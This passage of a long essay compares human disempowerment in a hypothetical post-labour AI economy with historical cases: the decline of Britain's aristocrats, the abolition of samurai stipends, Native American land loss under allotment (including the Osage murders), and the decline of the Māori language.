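A more serious problem is that Barnett's definition of "peaceful" already includes much of the good outcome. It rules out a future in which AI systems kill people, take away all their rights or leave them dramatically poorer. Few people would call the remaining possibilities a disaster. The important question is whether a group that has lost its power can make the peace last. Britain's aristocrats had advantages in doing this that people in a post-labour economy might lack.

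The industrialists who displaced Britain's aristocrats were human too, and they needed the same food, air and courts of law. Laws that protected a factory owner's property also protected a duke's. The two groups intermarried. Descendants of David Sassoon, a merchant born in Baghdad in 1792, married into the English aristocracy after the family had made a fortune in Asian trade. AI systems would not need a climate or food supply that suits people, and they could outbid people for land and energy without intending harm.

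Aristocrats also kept a political voice, since peers still had seats in the Lords and their relatives could vote. Above all, they could work. Younger sons became clergymen, lawyers and army officers, and from the 1880s many poorer aristocrats joined company boards. A landowner who lost everything could still sell his labour, but in a post-labour economy that labour would be worth almost nothing.

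## The samurai after their stipends were abolished

Japan's samurai were a hereditary class of warriors and officials. They lived on stipends, yearly payments in rice that passed from father to son, and unlike Britain's landowners, most did not own the source of their income. Two centuries of peace had left little need for them as warriors. They are probably the closest historical match for a population that lives on transfers after losing its function. A new government led by samurai took power in 1868 and ended the stipends within nine years.

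### A class on the payroll

Samurai families made up 5% or 6% of Japan's roughly 30 million people, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. The Tokugawa family of shoguns, or military rulers, had governed Japan since 1603 through 250 to 300 lords, each with his own domain. Samurai served the shogun or a lord as soldiers, officials and police. The law barred commoners from such work and samurai from trade.

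A family kept its stipend whether or not any of its members held a post. Sakeda and Akita trace the career of Abei Iwane, a samurai from northern Japan. His father received 65 koku of rice a year by inheritance (a koku is 180 litres) and another 35 for managing his domain's finances. According to Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, stipends made up more than half of a domain's spending, or about 70% counting the lord's own income.

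The central government later took over these payments, at a time when it also wanted to build railways and a modern army. *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) puts the cost at between a quarter and a third of government spending in the 1870s. The reference site Samurai Archives puts it at as much as half of state revenue around 1873. Even a quarter of government spending was a very large amount to pay to about a twentieth of the population.

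### How the government ended the stipends

In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, samurai from four domains, many of middle or low rank, overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. They cut the stipends of the shogun's own retainers first. By January 1870 these stipends had fallen by about 82%, which implies a halving time of less than ten months. Retainers who had held land yielding 3,000 koku or more and followed the Tokugawa family to its new, smaller domain now received 18 koku.

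Samurai elsewhere lost less, but still a great deal. The lords formally returned their domains to the emperor in 1869, and the government told them to reduce the stipends they paid. Many lords cut their highest-ranking samurai's stipends by 90% and spared the lowest ranks. By August 1871, when the government abolished the domains and took over their obligations, the stipends of samurai other than lords had fallen by 44%. The stipend of Abei, whose domain had fought for the shogun, had fallen to 16 koku.

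Conscription ended the samurai's monopoly on military service in January 1873. That December, the government introduced a tax on stipends, with rates from 0.2% to 35%, and offered to buy out anyone who received less than 100 koku. Those who accepted got six years' stipend, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8% interest. The government extended the offer to larger stipends in 1874, and about 95,000 people, a third of all recipients, took it. Many spent the money on living costs and were soon destitute, so the government closed the scheme in July 1875.

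It made conversion compulsory in August 1876. Each remaining recipient got bonds worth $m$ years of stipend at an interest rate $i$, and therefore kept a fraction $im$ of the old yearly income. Small recipients got better terms, as these examples from the schedule show:

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Years of stipend, $m$ | Interest rate, $i$ | Share of income kept, $im$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or more | 5 | 5% | 25% |
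| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7.5 | 5% | 37.5% |
| 100 to 150 | 11 | 6% | 66% |
| 75 to 100 | 11.5 | 7% | 80.5% |
| 30 to 40 | 13 | 7% | 91% |
| Below 25 | 14 | 7% | 98% |

A low-ranking household with a stipend of 32 yen a year received bonds worth 416 yen, almost exactly the average for the 262,000 people who got 7% bonds. The bonds paid 29 yen a year, so the conversion cost the household only 3 yen a year. The bond income came to 8 sen (0.08 yen) a day, while a construction labourer earned 24 sen a day and a poor family needed 100 to 120 yen a year. The household was poor because its stipend had been too small to live on even before 1876, and in many families earlier cuts to the stipend were the main reason for that.

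Inflation then reduced what the interest could buy. Until September 1875 the state had calculated stipends in rice, which protected recipients when food prices rose. It switched to fixed sums of money partly because rice was becoming more expensive, and so passed the risk of inflation to the samurai. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, so the household's 29 yen bought about half as much.

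Such a household could hardly avoid spending its capital. If it needed 100 yen a year and earned nothing else, it would run through 416 yen of bonds in just under five years, even if it could sell them at full price. Actual holdings fell about as fast. Nakamura gives figures for prefectures that had received 31% of all the bonds by value. By 1882–83, about five years after the government delivered the bonds, former samurai there held only 17.8% of the amount originally issued in those prefectures, so their holdings had halved about every two years. Some families had exchanged their bonds for bank shares, so the figure overstates their losses, but many of the bonds they still held were mortgaged. Prices fell again in the 1880s, which made the interest worth more, but by then most of it went to other people.

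The former lords fared much better than most of their retainers, who had to find work after the reform. The 519 recipients of 5% bonds, most of them former lords, received an average of about 60,500 yen in bonds, which paid some 3,000 yen a year. They had lost a larger fraction of their stipends than anyone else, but they could live well on the interest and reinvest some of it. The richest 67 were among Japan's highest earners for decades. The lords had also started from a better position, because the settlement of 1869 gave each of them a tenth of his domain's revenue for personal use, which was often at least as much as he had spent on his household before.

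### Why the samurai could not keep their stipends

Surprisingly, samurai leaders abolished the income of their own class. The historian Thomas Smith, cited by the Marxist writer Barker, contrasted the samurai with Alexis de Tocqueville's claim that aristocracies seldom give up their privileges without a long struggle. The leaders acted partly because many of them came from the middle and lower ranks, so they had little stipend to lose, and they now drew government salaries. They also believed that Japan needed a modern army and industry to resist foreign powers, and stipends used up money needed for both.

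Many of them also thought the payments were unjustified. Yoshida Kiyonari, the vice-minister of finance, thought the state could rightly cancel stipends without compensation and considered a plan to pay for two-thirds of them generous. When ministers made conversion compulsory, they argued that samurai no longer served a lord and so had no claim to be paid for service. Some recipients agreed. In 1874 Abei, who later became vice-president of the House of Representatives, complained to his governor that local officials were preventing him from giving up his stipend. He argued that anyone who took "an unearned income for even one day" deprived somebody else of a day's labour. But only 10% to 20% of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends.

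Others rebelled. Saigō Takamori, who had helped to lead the Restoration, led the largest revolt, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, from the former domain of Satsuma. In 1872 he had strongly supported a plan to cut samurai stipends by a third and buy out the rest. He left the government the next year, after his colleagues rejected an invasion of Korea. Satsuma's samurai had received the best terms in the country. Most of their bonds, by value, gave them ten years' stipend at 10% interest, which left their yearly income unchanged, so money was probably not their main grievance. They had also lost their domain, their monopoly of military service and, in March 1876, the right to wear swords.

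The government needed eight months to defeat the samurai rebels. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the samurai as expert swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. The rebels had rifles too, but they ran short of ammunition and could not easily replace their losses. The government could draw conscripts and supplies from the whole country, and a mostly conscript garrison held Kumamoto Castle against the rebels for more than seven weeks. Samurai elsewhere did not join the rebellion in large numbers, and many of the government's officers and policemen were former samurai.

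The stipends had cost about 34.6 million yen a year around 1869. By the end of the 1870s, the bonds and earlier buyouts provided an income of about 14.5 million yen, or 42% of the original amount. Nakamura adjusts this to 35% for 1878 to account for rising prices, which implies that the income halved in about six years. Landowners' share of Britain's largest fortunes took at least 23 years to halve. The samurai's income could fall faster because a government can end a payment by decree, while a landowner loses his position only as rivals grow richer, taxes accumulate or he sells.

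The order of events suggests that the government was more willing to abolish stipends once it no longer depended on samurai to fight. It introduced conscription in 1873, made the conversion of stipends compulsory three and a half years later and defeated the last big revolt with its new army. But the loss of their military role cannot fully explain the abolition, because the deepest cuts came before conscription. Defeat in the civil war and a shortage of money had already weakened the samurai's position.

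People who lived on a basic income in a post-labour economy would have a claim on the state similar to the samurai's, as citizens of some oil states do today. A government would find it harder to cut them off, because they would be nearly all of its voters. The samurai were a small minority without a vote on the matter, and the other 95% of the population paid for them through taxes. Voting would protect people's income only as long as votes still decided what the government did, and the samurai's history gives no evidence on whether they would.

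### How some families recovered

Most former samurai did badly at first. Sixty-eight domains had planned or tried to turn their samurai into farmers before 1871, but other people already owned the good land, and even the samurai who managed to become farmers were usually poor. In 1882, an inspector reported that former samurai in Ishikawa prefecture were idle, hungry and cold, and that few of those who had borrowed money to start businesses had succeeded. Yet Ishikawa had received more bonds per inhabitant than any prefecture except Tokyo. The inspector blamed laziness, but the law had also long kept samurai out of business, so they had little idea how to run one.

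Samurai who already had a second occupation found the change easier. Retainers in the Yonezawa domain had received such small stipends that many had been farming or making goods for generations. According to Samurai Archives, some of them used their bonds to buy looms and expand the family business.

Figures that group samurai with nobles, including their former lords, overstate how well samurai did in banking. The government let new banks use the bonds as capital, and the number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in about three years. Basco and Tang report that samurai and nobles together supplied 76% of the banks' capital in 1879, but much of this came from a single bank that the nobles had founded for themselves. Nakamura calculates that fewer than one in ten samurai became bank shareholders, and that the samurai share of the stock fell from 31% in 1880 to 23% in 1885. Merchants and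 moneylenders often ran the banks, and merchants received more than half of the lending.

The bonds helped to change the economy. Basco and Tang found that between 1874 and 1890, among prefectures with early railways, those with more bonds per person had faster growth in services and slower growth in farming and fishing. They found no clear gain in total output per person. Much of whatever profit the bonds made possible went to merchants, another case of value leakage.

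Samurai did much better in salaried work. Matsumoto and Okazaki (2017), in *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change*, studied 2,980 people who held imperial titles or honours in 1915. Sons of ordinary samurai made up more than 60% of those born before the Restoration, but a much smaller share of those born later. The shares of commoners' sons and of lords' and court nobles' sons rose. The share of lords' sons rose partly because the measure counts inherited titles, including those of two four-year-old boys.

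*The Last or Lasting Samurai?* (Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues, 2025) uses directories of prominent people published between 1903 and 1939. Samurai families made up about 5% of the population, but among men born in 1876–78, just too early to benefit from a wave of new secondary schools, they produced 11.7% of leading business managers, 26.9% of leading professionals and 31.9% of senior public servants. Samurai had held nearly all public posts before 1868, so if these men reached senior public posts in their late fifties, the samurai share of such posts halved about every forty years, far more slowly than their stipends shrank.

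Most samurai families could still have been poor despite this over-representation, since only about 8 in every 1,000 samurai boys reached these elites, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 commoner boys. The figures may also overstate how well the class as a whole did. One estimate puts samurai at 10% of the population in the early years of the new government, but some of the lowest-ranking families later became commoners, by choice or because officials refused to recognise them as samurai. Any of their descendants who stayed poor would not count as samurai.

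Education was probably the main way samurai families got back into the elite. Under the shoguns, the domains had run schools mainly for samurai. In the 1880s, when very few children went beyond elementary school, almost half of secondary pupils still came from samurai families. Ichimura and colleagues tested the effect of schooling by comparing boys just young enough to attend a prefecture's new secondary school with boys slightly too old. The new schools raised the number of samurai who became senior public servants by 79%, mainly through those who went on to an imperial university. Nearly all of these extra officials had fathers outside the elite.

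The poorest samurai may still have been unable to afford secondary school. It cost about 7.2 yen a year, according to Ichimura and colleagues, a quarter of the yearly interest on an average low-ranking family's bonds. Historians disagree about whether samurai pupils came mainly from families that had kept some wealth or whether samurai of all ranks valued education more because they had no family business to pass on.

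Samurai families kept their advantage for generations. They still supplied more than a fifth of top company managers in the 1930s, according to earlier research that Ichimura and colleagues cite. *Samurai Descendants and Social Mobility* (Yasuda, 1969) used a 1965 national survey and found that descendants of samurai were still ahead of other Japanese in occupation, education and income, though their lead was smaller than the previous generation's.

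The samurai as a class never got their stipends back. Those who recovered did so because a growing state and economy needed officials, teachers, doctors and managers, and their education had prepared them for this work. A post-labour economy would offer few such jobs.

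## Native American land under the allotment policy, 1887 to 1934

Native Americans owned about 136 million acres in 1887 and about 49 million in 1934. Settlers and the federal government acquired most of the difference under laws that recognised Native Americans as the owners, and they usually paid something for it. Native Americans had no part in writing the allotment laws, whereas Britain's landowners sat in the Parliament that taxed them and samurai leaders wrote the decrees that ended samurai stipends. The allotment period is therefore evidence about how well legal ownership protects people who have no say in the law.

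### Conquest came first

By 1887, tribes had already lost most of their land. Over several centuries, settlers and the government acquired more than two billion acres from them, often through violence or coercion, according to *Dams and tribal land loss in the United States*. On that figure, tribes in 1887 held less than 7% of their original land. They were also outnumbered. In 1881 Hiram Price, the commissioner of Indian affairs, compared fifty million Americans with a quarter of a million Indians and concluded that "The few must yield to the many", according to the Rutherford B. Hayes Presidential Library's *United States Indian Policy During The Late Nineteenth Century*. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, and Arizona and New Mexico kept many of them from voting until 1948.

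This limits the comparison with a post-labour economy. People who entered such an economy owning nearly everything would start out as voters and lawmakers, and no army would have defeated them. Native Americans lost their land because settlers wanted it and the army had made resistance hopeless, not because machines had made their work worthless. The speed of the loss is therefore poor evidence about market selection alone. The case is more informative about a later stage, when people still own property but no longer control the state that enforces their property rights.

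### How the Dawes Act worked

Most tribes treated their reservation as common property. Reformers in the eastern states thought that private farms would turn Indians into ordinary citizens, while western politicians and land speculators wanted the land for settlers. Both groups supported the General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act after Senator Henry Dawes. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* sets out its provisions, which worked in four steps:

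1. The president chose a reservation, and officials divided it into plots called allotments. The head of a household received 160 acres, a single adult or an orphan 80, and other children 40. If a family did not choose its land within four years, an official chose for it.
2. The government held each allotment in trust for 25 years. The family could use the land but could not sell or mortgage it.
3. The government bought the land left over, which it called "surplus", and sold it to settlers. It held the money for the tribe, but Congress decided how to spend it.
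4. When the trust ended, the family received a fee patent, a document that gave it full title. It could then sell the land, and the state could tax it.

Congress soon weakened the trust. From 1902, heirs could sell land they inherited, and a single "competent" heir could demand the sale of a whole allotment. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior end the trust early by issuing a fee patent to anyone he judged competent, without the owner's consent or even knowledge. These forced fee patents made the land taxable at once, and some families lost their farms at tax auctions because they thought the land was still in trust. A law of 1908 let the secretary sell a dead owner's allotment if he judged the heirs incompetent.

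The government was at first supposed to negotiate with tribes for the surplus land. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache required the consent of three-quarters of their adult men before they gave up any more land. In 1900 Congress opened their reservation anyway, for about a dollar an acre, under an agreement that lacked enough valid signatures. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty, so the tribes' title to their land gave them very little security.

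### What the government took and what owners sold

FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* gives the figures most accounts use for Native American land, 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* gives 136.4 million and 49.4 million in a yearly series based on official records. In that series, the total briefly fell to half its 1887 level in 1915 and stayed below half from soon after 1920, so the land took about 35 years to halve. The decline was fastest in the first 13 years, when Native Americans lost 52 million acres, a rate that would have halved their land in 19 years.

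State action accounts for most of the land loss. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation, tribes ceded or sold 60 million acres (69% of the loss) to the government as surplus, and another 27 million acres (31%) passed out of Indian hands after allotment. Officials allotted about 41 million acres under the Act, according to *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, so families lost about two-thirds of the land they had received.

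The share of land opened to settlers and the share of allotted land later lost varied a great deal between reservations. The tables in Wilson's 1935 government report, *Indian Land Problems / Land Planning Report*, show that the government opened 70% of the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho to settlers as surplus. Families there received the other 30% and had lost two-fifths of it by 1934. At Fort Peck in Montana, the surplus was 29% of the reservation, and Wilson records that about a fifth of the allotted land had left Indian ownership or trust.

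Even the 31% overstates how much land Native Americans chose to sell. It includes land that counties seized for unpaid taxes and land that officials sold after its owner died. The 1935 tables also count a plot as lost once its owner had a fee patent, though some of those owners still lived on it. Other families' sales were legally voluntary, but they had little choice. The Act provided no farming equipment or training, and nobody could borrow against land in trust, so some families had nothing else to sell when they needed money.

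Those who did sell got far more than tribes had received for surplus land. By about 1910, sales of inherited allotments had brought roughly $15 an acre, compared with the dollar or so that the government paid the Kiowa and their neighbours. The comparison is rough because land prices were rising and the plots differed in quality, but it suggests that owners lost more to a buyer who could set the terms by law than to buyers who had to bid against each other.

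Reformers blamed many of the losses on Indians' failure to farm. The historian E. A. Schwartz disputes this in *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (2023), an essay for the Native American Documents Project. He compared reservations by how much of their land was tillable. On 13 reservations where the allotments covered less than the tillable area, Indians nearly doubled the land they farmed between 1887 and 1904 and more than tripled their grain harvest. On 28 others, officials had allotted about three times as much land as was tillable, and the harvest fell by almost half. Schwartz concludes that people sensibly declined to farm unprofitable land.

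At first, collectively owned land was not much safer than allotted land. Schwartz found that 47 reservations and other units still unallotted in 1904 had lost over 37% of their land since 1887. Butler and Gutmann's total for all Indian land, allotted and unallotted, fell by 39% between 1887 and 1903. The two figures cover different sets of land, but they are close enough to suggest that the Dawes Act was one of several ways to meet a demand for land that would have led to losses even without it.

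The economist Leonard Carlson tested this idea with two statistical models. One assumed that officials chose reservations for allotment to benefit Indians, and the other that they chose those most useful to settlers, speculators and merchants. The second fitted the record better. Arizona had 18.7 million acres of Indian land in 1934, well over a third of the national total, and Wilson classes almost all of it as unallotted forest and grazing land. Tribes there kept more because fewer outsiders wanted desert, so the national acreage understates the loss in value.

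Indians also got less from the land they still owned than its acreage suggests. By 1920, whites leased 17.6 million of the remaining 72.7 million acres, or about a quarter. *The Problem of Indian Administration*, a government-commissioned survey of 1928 usually called the Meriam Report, found families on almost every reservation living in poverty despite having resources that could have supported them. Its chapter *General Economic Conditions* partly attributed this poverty to the land, much of which was dry or mountainous and hard to sell except in very large tracts.

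### How allotment affected survival

The 1910 census recorded when Indian households had received their allotments. Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024), in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy*, used these dates to estimate how the policy affected child deaths. They compared women within the same tribe, adjusting for their age at the census, the number of children they had borne and whether they spoke English. Each additional childbearing year under the policy was associated with a rise of about 0.37 percentage points in the share of a woman's children who had died. For a woman who received land at 18 rather than 35, the 17 additional years imply a rise of about 6 points from the 37% share among women allotted at 35, a relative increase of 17%. The study's revised summary gives the increase as a little more than 15%.

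No good mortality data exist from before 1900, so Miller and colleagues could not rule out that the groups were already diverging. However, they found little sign that the age at which women would later receive land predicted child deaths in the 1900 census. An earlier paper, *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Hacker and Haines, 2006), also linked allotment to higher child mortality. It linked speaking English to lower mortality, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Assimilation policy as a whole may therefore have harmed children's survival less than the division of land did.

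Miller and colleagues' estimate for total mortality is much less secure. For each tribe, they compared how many people born in a given year were recorded in the 1900 and 1910 censuses. In tribes allotted between those years, the numbers shrank by about a third relative to other tribes, which they translate into a loss of 14 years of life expectancy, or roughly 20%. If 14 years was 20% of life expectancy, people in unallotted tribes could expect to live to about 70, which no country achieved at the time. Miller and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute levels. Some of the missing people may also have been alive but no longer recorded under their tribe.

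### The Osage headrights

The Osage of Oklahoma avoided most of the ways other tribes lost land. They had bought their reservation in the 1870s, and the Dawes Act exempted them. When Congress divided the reservation in 1906, the tribe negotiated unusually good terms. Its 2,229 enrolled members split the entire surface among themselves, about 657 acres each, which left no surplus for settlers. They kept the oil, gas and other minerals in common. Each member received a headright, an equal share of the mineral income, which heirs could inherit but the owner could not freely sell.

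Oil then made the Osage some of the richest people in the world. In 1925 a single headright paid about $13,000, roughly ten times an ordinary worker's yearly wage, and a family could hold several. If legal title were enough to secure control, the Osage should have had control of this wealth.

Many Osage could not spend their own money. Officials withheld certificates of competency from some, mostly those with half or more Osage ancestry. In 1921 Congress limited adults without a certificate to $1,000 a quarter, less than a third of what a headright paid in its best year. County courts appointed guardians, usually local white lawyers and businessmen, who had to approve their wards' purchases. Some guardians sold goods to their wards at inflated prices or took the money. A government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. This was an extreme case of value leakage.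 The Osage had even less control over their guardians than shareholders have over managers, because they could not dismiss the guardians who were cheating them.

The restriction on sales kept outsiders from buying headrights, but they could still inherit them. William Hale, a prominent local rancher, exploited this. His nephew Ernest Burkhart had married an Osage woman, Mollie Kyle. Hale's associates shot and killed one of Mollie's sisters in 1921 and blew up another's house in 1923, killing that sister and her husband. Mollie's mother probably died of poison. Each death moved wealth towards Mollie and so towards her husband. Local authorities solved almost none of the cases, and the tribe eventually paid for federal investigators. Burkhart pleaded guilty in 1926, and a jury convicted Hale in 1929. The official count for the early 1920s is at least 24 murders, but many suspicious deaths were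 never investigated.

In 1925 Congress barred people who were not Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone with half or more Osage ancestry. The Osage have kept roughly three-quarters of the headrights for more than a century, and outsiders now hold the rest. The Osage lost most of the surface land, which owners with certificates could sell. Shared ownership and limits on sale preserved the asset but failed for years to protect the income or the owners' lives.

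### Restrictions on sale as a protection

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and kept the remaining trust land in trust indefinitely. One reason was the Meriam Report's criticism of the policy. The economist Fred McChesney has suggested that another was the Bureau of Indian Affairs' wish to protect its budget, because it would have run out of work if it had handed over all the land it managed. In New Zealand, where individual title had also made Māori land easier to buy, sales continued for longer.

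The new protection was incomplete. Owners could still ask the secretary of the interior to release their land from trust, and land also left trust when a non-Indian inherited it. On the Crow reservation in Montana, individually owned trust land fell from 1.76 million to 1.39 million acres between 1947 and 1957, according to Murray's *Indian Land Transactions*. At that rate it would halve in about 30 years, slightly faster than all Indian land had shrunk under allotment. Nationally, individual trust land fell from 17.6 million acres in 1939 to 10.7 million in 1970, while land owned by tribes grew from 35.4 million to 39.6 million.

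Keeping land in trust also made it less useful. A bank will not lend against land it cannot seize, and ownership is divided among the heirs each time an owner dies. If each owner leaves three heirs, a plot has 81 owners after four generations. In 1987 the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. The tract earned $1,080 a year and cost an estimated $17,560 a year to administer.

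In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) used satellite images from 1974 to 2012 to measure the long-run cost of keeping allotted land in trust. They compared trust plots with plots under full title in the same two-mile squares, where the land looked alike. Officials might have released the plots of more capable farmers first, so the team also used differences unrelated to ability. For example, children born later received their allotments later and were less likely to get full title before 1934. Full title raised land use by about half a standard deviation. Dippel and colleagues valued that increase at between $973 and $4,765 an acre, but UCLA Anderson Review gives a range of $4,000 to $15,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

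These figures measure what happened to the land, but the heirs of its first owners often did not benefit. Much of the land with full title now belongs to outsiders, so part of its higher value is wealth that Native families lost along with the land. A restriction that lowers a plot's value by a third may still leave its owners better off than selling under pressure would. The right comparison would track how the families fared, which satellite images cannot show.

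Tribal ownership may avoid some of the problems of individual trust land, because a tribe does not have to find hundreds of heirs before it can build something. Dippel and colleagues found that, since 1974, buildings and other development have spread on tribal land about as quickly as on reservation land with full title, and faster than on individual trust land. However, earlier research that Anderson (2016) described to the US Commission on Civil Rights put the farm value of tribal trust land 85% to 90% below that of reservation land with full title, and of individual trust land only 30% to 40% below. Research on incomes also suggests that split ownership does harm. Leonard, Parker and Anderson found that from 1970 to 2010, reservations with a middling share of prime farmland had lower incomes per person than those with very little or a lot. After they accounted for split ownership, better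 land went with higher incomes, as it does in other American counties.

### How much came back

About 56 million acres are now in trust, up from 49.4 million in 1934. Native Americans have therefore regained about 6.6 million acres, or 8% of what they lost after 1887. Around four-fifths of that gain had appeared in the official figures by 1939, after the government began buying land for tribes. However, the figures are erratic in the 1930s, and some of the rise may reflect better counting. The trust total also excludes land that tribes own outright, but the recovery has still been much smaller and slower than the loss.

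The largest recent programme added little to the total amount of land in trust, because most of the land it bought was already in trust. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the government for mismanaging the money it held for individual landowners. The settlement, which Congress approved in 2010, provided $1.9 billion to buy small shares of land from willing owners and transfer them to tribes. By its end in 2022, the programme had spent about $1.7 billion and transferred the equivalent of nearly 3 million acres, which reduced the number of owners per plot and gave tribes more control.

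Direct returns of land are smaller. In 2016 the Osage Nation paid the market price of $74 million to buy back a 43,000-acre ranch on its former reservation. The Yurok tribe in California completed the recovery of about 47,000 acres in 2025 with help from a conservation group. Courts have more often awarded money than land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken from the Sioux in 1877, but the Sioux have refused the payment because they want the land.

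*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) restored some tribal authority but left land with its private owners. Oklahoma had treated the Creek reservation as abolished for over a century, after allotment and statehood. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished it, so the state could not prosecute tribal members for major crimes there. Later rulings applied the same reasoning to neighbouring tribes, and the affected reservations cover nearly half of Oklahoma. In 2022 the court narrowed the ruling's practical effect by allowing the state to prosecute non-Indians who commit crimes against Indians on reservations.

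## Māori language and land: decline and partial recovery

The Māori of New Zealand lost most of their land to settlers, through a process resembling allotment in the United States, and nearly lost their language during the twentieth century. Since the 1970s they have tried to recover both. Families largely chose to stop speaking the language, though under heavy pressure, and a later generation set out to revive it with help from the state.

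### How the Native Land Court broke up Māori land

In 1840 the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which promised Māori they could keep their land for as long as they wished. Settlers were then a tiny minority. By the early 1860s there were about as many Europeans as Māori, according to the Waitangi Tribunal (1986), a permanent commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty. The Māori population fell from well over 100,000 to 42,100 in 1896, largely because of diseases new to the country.

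By 1860 the Crown had bought nearly all of the South Island, but Māori still held about 80% of the North Island. War then broke out there, and the government confiscated more than three million acres from tribes it accused of rebellion. It later returned or paid for about half.

The Native Land Court led to much larger losses. From 1865 it replaced the customary ownership of tribes and families with titles that settlers could buy. At first it named no more than ten owners for a block, even if hundreds of people lived there. Their communities expected these owners to act as trustees, but the law let them sell without asking anyone else. From 1873 the court listed every owner, so buyers could approach them one at a time. A single applicant could bring a whole block before the court, and everyone else with a claim then had to attend, often for weeks in a distant town, or risk losing their claim.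 Many families paid for surveys, lawyers and lodging on credit and sold land to clear the debt.

Māori held about 40% of the North Island by 1890, a quarter by 1911 and 9% by 1939. Over the whole period, their share halved about every 25 years, compared with every 35 years for Native American land under allotment.

### How children stopped speaking Māori

The Māori language survived the worst decades of land loss, and at the start of the twentieth century most Māori still used it as their everyday language. The linguist Bruce Biggs gave figures for schoolchildren to the Tribunal, and Te Tai's *Te Mana o te Reo Māori*, a history of the language, gives estimates for all Māori in 1900 and 1960. The figures for 1973 and 1996 come from the Ministry of Social Development's *Māori language speakers*.

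| Year | Schoolchildren who could speak Māori | All Māori who could speak it |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | | 95% (fluent) |
| 1913 | 90% | |
| 1953 | 26% | |
| 1960 | | 25% (fluent) |
| 1973 | | 18% (fluent) |
| 1975 | under 5% | |
| 1996 | | 25% (conversational) |

The share of Māori children who spoke Māori halved about every 22 years between 1913 and 1953, and then about every nine years until 1975. The share of all Māori who spoke it fell more slowly because adults seldom forget their first language. Children can therefore stop learning a language decades before it seems rare.

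Population growth also hid the decline. If 95% of Māori were fluent when their population was at its lowest in the 1890s, there were about 40,000 fluent speakers. In the 1970s the researcher Richard Benton estimated 64,000, so the number of speakers had risen by more than half while the language was disappearing from homes. The youngest child spoke Māori fluently in only 170 of 4,090 households with children in Benton's survey.

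The decline of the language began in schools. An act of 1867 made English the language of the Native schools, according to TKI's *Te Reo Timeline*, and many teachers punished children who spoke Māori, even in the playground. Education officials told the Waitangi Tribunal that this had never been official policy. Sir James Henare, a former commander of the Māori Battalion who as a boy had to cut the cane for his own punishment, replied that there must then have been "an extremely effective gentlemen's agreement". In a survey of Taupō described in NZCER's *Stories of te reo*, nearly half of those interviewed said that teachers had strapped them for speaking Māori, and this was one of the main reasons they had not taught it to their children.

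Punishment can explain only part of the decline, because 90% of Māori schoolchildren still spoke the language nearly half a century after the act. Children could still speak it outside school. The decisive change came when those who had suffered at school became parents and spoke English to their own children, to spare them the punishment and give them a better chance of a job. A school inspector had told Henare's class that English was "the bread-and-butter language".

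Children then lost the places where they might still have learned Māori, as many Māori moved to the cities for work during and after the Second World War. Officials scattered the migrants' homes among those of Europeans, a policy known as "pepper-potting". Radio and, from 1960, television were almost entirely in English. In the early 1960s, even Māori who ran playcentres for small children advised parents to speak English to prepare the children for school.

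Each family that switched to English made Māori less useful to the families that still spoke it. The civil servant Jack Hunn wrote in a 1961 government report that each Māori who could no longer speak the language made the culture harder to keep going (quoted in The Spinoff's *Fifty years of fighting for te reo Māori*).

### The Abrams and Strogatz model

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, turned this feedback into an equation. Suppose a share $x$ of the population speaks language X and everyone else speaks Y. Then

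$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\left[(1-x)\,x^{a}s - x\,(1-x)^{a}(1-s)\right]$$

The first term represents people who switch from Y to X, and the second represents those who switch the other way. The status of X, $s$, is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the social and economic opportunities open to its speakers, and Y has status $1-s$. The exponent $a$ measures how strongly people favour the more common language, and $c$ sets the speed of switching. If the languages have equal status and $a$ is 2, the equation becomes the one for conformity in cultural copying.

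When $a$ is above 1, one language always drives out the other. Which one wins depends on whether $x$ starts above or below a tipping point $x^*$:

$$\frac{x^*}{1-x^*} = \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to 42 regions of Europe and South America where Welsh, Scottish Gaelic, Quechua or another minority language had declined, and found that $a$ was about 1.31. With that value, a language with a status of 0.4 survives only if more than 79% of people speak it. Only a fifth of Māori now speak the Māori language. In the model, a language with that share of speakers keeps shrinking unless its status is above about 0.61, far higher than its rival's.

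The model's fit to historical data is weaker support than it seems, because *Language extinction and linguistic fronts* fitted a different model to the same data at least as well. The original model also assumes that everyone speaks only one language and mixes freely with everyone else. Neither was true in New Zealand, where many Māori were bilingual by 1900 and isolated villages kept the language alive for decades. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017) concludes that, if the fitted value of $a$ is right, minority languages will probably die out unless they can avoid competing at all. Migration to the cities ended much of the isolation that had protected the Māori language.

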